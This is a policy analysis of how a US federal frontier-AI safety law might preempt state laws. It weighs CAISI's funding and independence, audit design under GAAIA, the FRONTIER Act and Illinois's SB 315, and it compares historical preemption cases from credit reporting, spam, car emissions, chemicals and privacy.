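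### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the first congressional caucus on AI safety. They plan to develop legislation, endorse existing bipartisan bills and arrange briefings for members after serious incidents. The caucus would also give members outside the relevant committees a way to influence AI bills, according to Whitesides's office (*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026).

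Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). With the three co-chairs, the caucus has 29 members, eight of them Republicans. Three of the eight come from Utah, Fiefia's state.

The caucus members agree that AI safety matters but want very different laws. Greg Casar wants to ban the release of superintelligent AI, while Obernolte wrote two bills that would preempt state laws. Trahan, another founding member, published her floor-preemption outline the day the caucus began. The launch announcement sets no policy on preemption, which probably made it easier for all three to join.

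Even if all eight Republicans were still in office and voted for a bill, they would supply only about a quarter of the extra House votes that Democrats might need to override a veto. But the members can help before any vote, for example by agreeing on how to define a reportable incident or on rules for auditors, subjects that divide the parties less than preemption does.

### Which partners would trade, and which are needed

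The table compares what each group would gain or lose under the main proposals, measured against having no deal.

| Proposal | Safety advocates | Child-safety groups | Unions | State officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Lose state laws | Lose state laws | Lose state laws | Lose power |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Lose state frontier laws | Keep some laws, open to challenge | Keep some laws, open to challenge | Lose power or federal money |
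| White House talks, June 2026 | Gain nothing; might lose state laws | Gain federal laws; lose some state power | Gain nothing; might lose state laws | Lose some power |
| GAAIA, June 2026 | Gain federal duties; lose state frontier laws | Gain little; might lose state laws | Gain research on jobs; might lose state laws | Lose power over model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Gain federal duties; lose state frontier laws | Keep state laws | Keep workplace laws | Lose power on three subjects |

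Leicht predicted that larger partners would trade away frontier safety. Both of Blackburn's negotiations fit that prediction, because she sought protections for children and artists but no duties on frontier developers. However, a senator, rather than those partners, offered the trades, and neither produced a law. Common Sense Media rejected the first, and the child-safety groups were uneasy about the second. The groups' request for the GUARD Act suggests that some might have accepted a deal that gave them more, but nobody offered terms that led to an agreement.

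The reaction to GAAIA suggests that safety advocates also need those partners. The bill mainly served frontier safety and threatened other groups' state laws. It lost the support of most of the coalition on its first day, and its sponsors had to rewrite it within seven weeks.

Unions and child-safety groups can let a frontier safety bill pass by staying neutral, which is much less to ask of them than campaigning for audits. The FRONTIER Act might have won that neutrality because it left most of their state laws alone. The bill never came to a vote, so it is still unknown whether neutrality would have been enough.

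Sponsors could try to get child-safety groups to campaign for the bill by adding child-safety provisions to it. But the bill would then be subject to the dispute between the House and Senate over the duty of care, and the internet-rights groups that dislike KOSA might oppose it. Democrats also disagreed about whether the House's KIDS Act should be a floor or a ceiling for state law. Rep. Ted Lieu said it was "not how I would write the bill". Trahan and Liccardo urged their colleagues to accept it as a strong compromise, according to an article posted by Lieu's office.

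## Whether a federal law would work and could be revised

Even if a coalition held together to pass a bill, the federal duties in it would be only as effective as officials made them. Safety advocates who gave up state laws would therefore depend on a small office in the Commerce Department. If that office did little, they would have to persuade Congress to amend the law.

### What a federal agency could do that a state cannot

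Bullock argues for federal regulation because he thinks AI could seriously affect national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If AI then needed heavy regulation, he expects only the federal government could provide it. Officials can't learn such work in a few days or months, so he wants the government to start building expertise aggressively and as soon as possible. On this view, an audit law passed in 2027 would be useful partly because it would give officials practice.

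The main tool would be rulemaking, in which Congress writes a general duty into a statute and an agency writes the binding details, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. For AI audits, the details could include which records an auditor must see, what qualifications it needs and whether it may also sell the developer other services. The agency can revise its rules as models change, without waiting for Congress.

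Illinois's audit law, SB 315, has no such rules to rely on. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The accounting profession spent decades writing such standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so developers and their auditors will largely decide what the phrase means.

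No public body has defined a good audit, which led to two complaints about Illinois's bill to regulate powerful AI models. In May 2026 John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said he saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported. The sponsors then amended the bill to specify who could do an audit and what it should include. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

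The Illinois attorney general could try to define one in court. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But lawsuits settle disputes one at a time, after an audit has gone wrong. Illinois also has no specialist AI regulator to help. In an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, "the Agency" is the state's emergency management and homeland security office.

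The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve the other problem in Illinois, that developers choose and pay their auditors. Developers would still choose and pay them, but the auditors who judge the largest companies' safety measures would hold licences that officials could revoke. The risk of losing a licence should discourage leniency if officials are willing to revoke one.

The Illinois audits don't start until January 2028, so replacing them might make little difference at first. If the FRONTIER Act had become law in January 2027, its compliance audits could have started in January 2028 too. If Congress passed it a year later, states would lose audits that were already under way, and developers might have no audit duty until 2029.

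### CAISI's money and staff

GAAIA would have given this work to CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. The center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. It also has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

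CAISI's budget is tiny for a regulator. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer reports a smaller gap, with the British institute receiving almost six times as much, because it counts a temporary loan that raises CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

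The think tank IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. A limited version could run basic tests and write baseline standards for $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would cost $84 million.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regular 2026 budget | $10 million |
| 2026 budget with the loan | About $15 million |
| House bill to put CAISI into law | $20 million |
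| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| GAAIA | $100 million |

IFP's estimates cover testing and standards, but not licensing auditors or punishing companies. If CAISI did everything on IFP's list and also became a regulator, GAAIA's $100 million would leave $16 million for regulation. IFP also puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the regular 2026 budget would pay for about 28 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or anything else.

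Members of both parties want to spend more on CAISI. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Obernolte to give it a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that he proposed raising its funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know what it would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer gives another reason for the lower figure, a House rule that stopped the committee from authorizing more than $20 million.

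Even when a law authorizes a sum, Congress still has to provide the money in a spending bill. Congress had not finished its 2027 spending bills by late November, and FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that the stopgap law funding the Energy Department would expire on 11 December. The FRONTIER Act doesn't authorize a specific sum for its new Under Secretary, so its supporters would have to win that money separately.

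Earlier preemption laws that relied on federal expertise had much larger agencies behind them. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. They also warn supporters of preemption that critics blame both agencies for slowing innovation too much. A federal AI regulator could likewise delay developers' products, even if preemption spared them from dealing with fifty state legislatures.

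### Whether officials would use their powers

More money for CAISI would not settle who controls it. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and in November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still filling in as director.

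CAISI also stopped publishing its test results in June. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House to ask about reports of an order to stop (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the halt and CAISI's lack of a permanent director (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had not resumed publication by November.

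In October the administration was planning to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report in The Information. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

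The Fable 5 order suggests that even good testing may not influence the government's decisions. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Senior White House staff, the Treasury Secretary and business leaders were competing to influence the president, and no official was legally required to consider CAISI's findings. A statute could change that by requiring a finding from CAISI before any order to stop a model.

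Lutnick's scepticism about AI safety is harder to legislate around. Bullock notes that some other Cabinet members took the risks more seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, but that Lutnick had not publicly changed his position. Under a law passed in 2027, he or another Trump appointee would probably write the first rules. A new administration could rewrite them from 2029, but it would have to repeat the drafting and comment process.

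Congress can let states enforce a federal law in case the federal agency neglects it. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress did this with nutrition labels around 1990. Food companies wanted one national label, while state leaders feared weak rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote strict rules and let states enforce them but not change them. Both Obernolte–Trahan bills would also let state attorneys general enforce parts of the federal law. That would help if Commerce ignored clear violations, but attorneys general could not write the minimum standards if Commerce failed to.

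### What happens after a failed audit

If a licensed auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate but did not think a catastrophe was imminent, GAAIA did not clearly require the developer to fix them. CAISI might have tried to require this through its power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the audit system. Bullock doubted that judges would allow this, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that claim large powers from broad phrases.

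The Supreme Court made such arguments riskier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court recognised, however, that Congress can explicitly give an agency discretion, in which case judges mainly check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion.

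The wording of each power therefore matters. GAAIA explicitly grants the power to set the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks, so a judge would probably accept reasonable standards under it. A requirement to act on a failed audit would be more likely to survive a court challenge under the FRONTIER Act than under GAAIA, because the FRONTIER Act expressly lets the Under Secretary decide by rule when developers must take corrective action. Until the Under Secretary wrote that rule, however, a developer could reject an auditor's advice with little legal risk, and afterwards it could sue to delay the rule.

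### Credit reports: a sunset that Congress removed

If federal officials did the job badly, safety advocates would want the states to have their powers back. GAAIA's sunset clause would have returned those powers automatically after three years, but the best-known precedent is discouraging.

In 1996 Congress amended the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the files that companies keep on people's borrowing. Banks and credit bureaus gained national rules that preempted state law on several subjects, such as how bureaus investigate disputed entries and how related companies share customer data. Consumers gained new federal protections, including a requirement that lenders report accurate information. A few state laws on the preempted subjects, listed in the act, stayed in force. The amendments would also let states pass new laws on those subjects from 1 January 2004, provided the laws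 protected consumers better than the federal act.

That never happened. California passed a strict financial privacy law in August 2003, which limited how related companies could share data. In December, four weeks before the expiry date, Congress made the preemption permanent in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act. In return, consumers received benefits including a free annual report from each national credit bureau and new protection against identity theft. A federal appeals court later held that federal law overrode part of California's limits on data sharing.

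Although the expiry date forced Congress to negotiate again, as Trahan hoped GAAIA's would, it also gave the industry seven years to prepare. The states would have regained their powers if Congress had done nothing, but the industry had enough support in both parties to get Congress to act.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act had a similar history. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Two cases cannot show how often sunset clauses fail to end a law, and both involved bans that were popular with a large industry. AI developers would be at least as motivated to push for renewing federal preemption of state AI laws.

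GAAIA's sunset had a weakness that the credit law's did not. The 1996 consumer protections were permanent, so consumer groups could let preemption expire without losing them. GAAIA's duties would reportedly have expired along with its preemption, so safety advocates who wanted to keep the audits would have needed Congress to act, and the industry could have demanded more preemption in return.

Useful federal laws can also lapse by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, had wide support but expired on 30 September 2025, as the government was about to shut down. Congress did not revive it until November. GAAIA included a section to renew it.

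### Junk email: a weaker federal law with no end date

In September 2003 California banned advertisers from sending commercial email to people who had neither asked for it nor already done business with them. The law let recipients sue for damages. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, but in December President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, a federal law that overrode most of the California law from that date.

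Marketers gained one national rule that let them email anyone until that person opted out. In return, they had to identify themselves honestly and honour opt-out requests. States kept their laws against false or deceptive email and their general laws on fraud and computer crime. Ordinary recipients gained no federal right to sue.

More than twenty years later, the federal rule is still opt-out. California could not show that its stricter rule worked, because Congress overrode it before it took effect. The preemption clause was fairly narrow, covering only state laws that "expressly" regulated commercial email. A preemption clause can therefore leave most state law in place and still remove the one strict rule that the industry fears.

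If California's legislature passes the plan for state shutdown orders and licensed auditors, developers will have a new reason to seek a federal law before the strictest parts take effect. Safety advocates should then expect better federal offers, but also more pressure to accept a federal ceiling on state rules.

### Car emissions: one state with permission to go further

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that carmakers first argued that California was a special case that other states and the federal government need not follow. They began asking for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own. In 1965 Congress let federal officials regulate car emissions, and in 1967 it overrode the states' rules. Only California could ask for a waiver to keep stricter standards.

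Carmakers had found they could manage two sets of rules but not more. In 1977 Congress let other states copy California's standards, which allowed drivers elsewhere to benefit without adding a third set. Federal officials could also see whether a stricter rule was practical before adopting a similar one.

A law on frontier AI could use the same design. California might keep the power to set stricter rules on audits and incidents, while other states could choose between its rules and the federal ones. Developers would then face at most two standards, so they could no longer object that they faced fifty. They would probably still oppose the arrangement, because California is the state most likely to write demanding rules.

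California's waivers are vulnerable because they depend on federal permission. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling waivers for several of the state's vehicle rules, including its planned phase-out of new petrol cars. Congress had passed them under a special procedure that required only a simple majority in the Senate. California sued. An AI waiver would be safer if the statute granted the power to California directly, since the state would not need to keep applying for it.

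### Chemicals: preemption that waits for the regulator

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, states could generally restrict a chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted on it, which the agency seldom did. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and several states began restricting chemicals themselves. By the 2010s manufacturers wanted a stronger federal law because they preferred one credible regulator to a growing number of state bans.

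Congress reformed federal chemical regulation in 2016 with large majorities from both parties. The EPA had to review existing chemicals by set deadlines and could restrict those that posed an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers gained more preemption, including a temporary freeze on new state restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the agency studied it. States kept the restrictions they had adopted before 22 April 2016, as well as older programmes such as California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about dangerous chemicals.

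The agency missed many of its deadlines and did not finish its first ban under the new review process, on the main remaining form of asbestos, until March 2024. But Congress had anticipated some delay, so the freeze on new state restrictions ended if the agency missed its deadline for studying a chemical.

The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, and its preemption would start at once. Congress could instead preempt state audit laws only once federal audits were under way, and restore the states' power if Commerce missed a deadline. This would address many of the doubts about Lutnick and CAISI's budget, because the industry would lose preemption if the federal audits were neglected, which would give developers a reason to lobby for a competent regulator.

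A weak statute can also last a long time. Congress took forty years to replace the 1976 chemical law, even though people on all sides complained about it.

### Privacy: a deal that one large state blocked

In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have given companies preemption of most state privacy laws, and consumers national limits on the collection of their data and a restricted right to sue. States would have kept some laws, including Illinois's strict rules on fingerprints and face scans.

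California already had a strong privacy law and did not want a federal limit on state protections. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a San Francisco Democrat, said in September that the bill did not guarantee the same protection as California's law, and the House never voted on it. Apart from preemption, the bill also faced opposition from Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and thought its enforcement was too weak.

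States kept passing privacy laws after the bill was rejected. Five states had general privacy laws when the committee voted, and about twenty had them by 2025, though many were weaker than California's. People in the other states still have no comparable protection. A second federal bill, which also would have preempted state laws, failed in 2024. Cantwell co-wrote that bill and is now in line to chair the committee again. Her record suggests she might accept preemption of AI laws in exchange for sufficiently strong federal rules.

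### When states would regain their powers

In most of these cases, state laws created the pressure for a federal one. Companies wanted Congress to act because of Vermont's food labels, California's email ban and the spread of state emissions rules. A federal ceiling removes much of that pressure. Bullock, in his 2025 essay on federalism, similarly argued of the moratorium that Congress would have less reason to negotiate a policy once it had granted preemption. Congress would likewise have less reason to strengthen a weak federal law that already preempted the states.

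The cases also show that negotiators can choose from several ways of returning power to the states.

| Design | Example | When states could act again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Credit reporting, 1996; GAAIA | On that date | Congress can renew the preemption |
| Waiver | California's car rules | When federal officials agree | Officials or Congress can withdraw it |
| Preemption tied to the regulator's work | Chemicals, 2016 | If the regulator misses its deadline | The regulator can meet the deadline with weak rules |
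| No end date | Junk email; FRONTIER Act | When Congress passes a new law | A filibuster or veto can block it |

Under Trahan's floor, states would keep the power to pass stronger laws. If she cannot get a floor, making preemption depend on the regulator's work would protect safety advocates better than a sunset alone. This protection would apply automatically if the agency was slow, although someone might have to sue to establish that it had missed a deadline.

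### How AI's pace changes the comparison

In Bullock's historical examples, regulation developed slowly. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, states became its main regulators starting in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935. States kept many other powers, such as licensing electricians. Each level of government had decades to find out which problems it handled well.

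AI may change too quickly to wait that long. In November 2025, Bullock noted that ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier and suggested that two years might be a better limit for preemption. If Commerce took two years to write its audit rules, GAAIA's three-year freeze would have had only a year left when the rules took effect. Congress would then have had to decide whether to renew the freeze with almost no evidence on whether the federal audits worked.

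Legal categories could also become outdated before a clause expired. GAAIA's definition of development covers what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment". Just Security notes that AI agents that adjust their own parameters while they work do not fit neatly into development and deployment phases. Under GAAIA, a state might be free to regulate that later training, or a court might treat it as development of a new model. The FRONTIER Act depends less on this distinction because it preempts by subject. But its three subjects could also become outdated, as Trahan's addition of recursive self-improvement four months later suggests.

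Mistakes might also be harder to repair in AI. Congress can correct a bad rule on credit reports after some people have suffered from it, but correcting an AI rule after a catastrophe that killed thousands of people would be too late for them. Seven years of weak rules, or even three, could therefore do much more harm in AI than in credit reporting.

Rapid change does give Congress more occasions to revise a law. Bullock told Transformer that nothing might happen until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", after which there might be sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The events of 2026 partly support him, since Mythos, the Fable order and the Hugging Face attack changed within months what members of Congress were willing to propose. Yet by early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law or given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so an advocate who accepts a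 weak ceiling cannot rely on Congress to strengthen it after the next incident.
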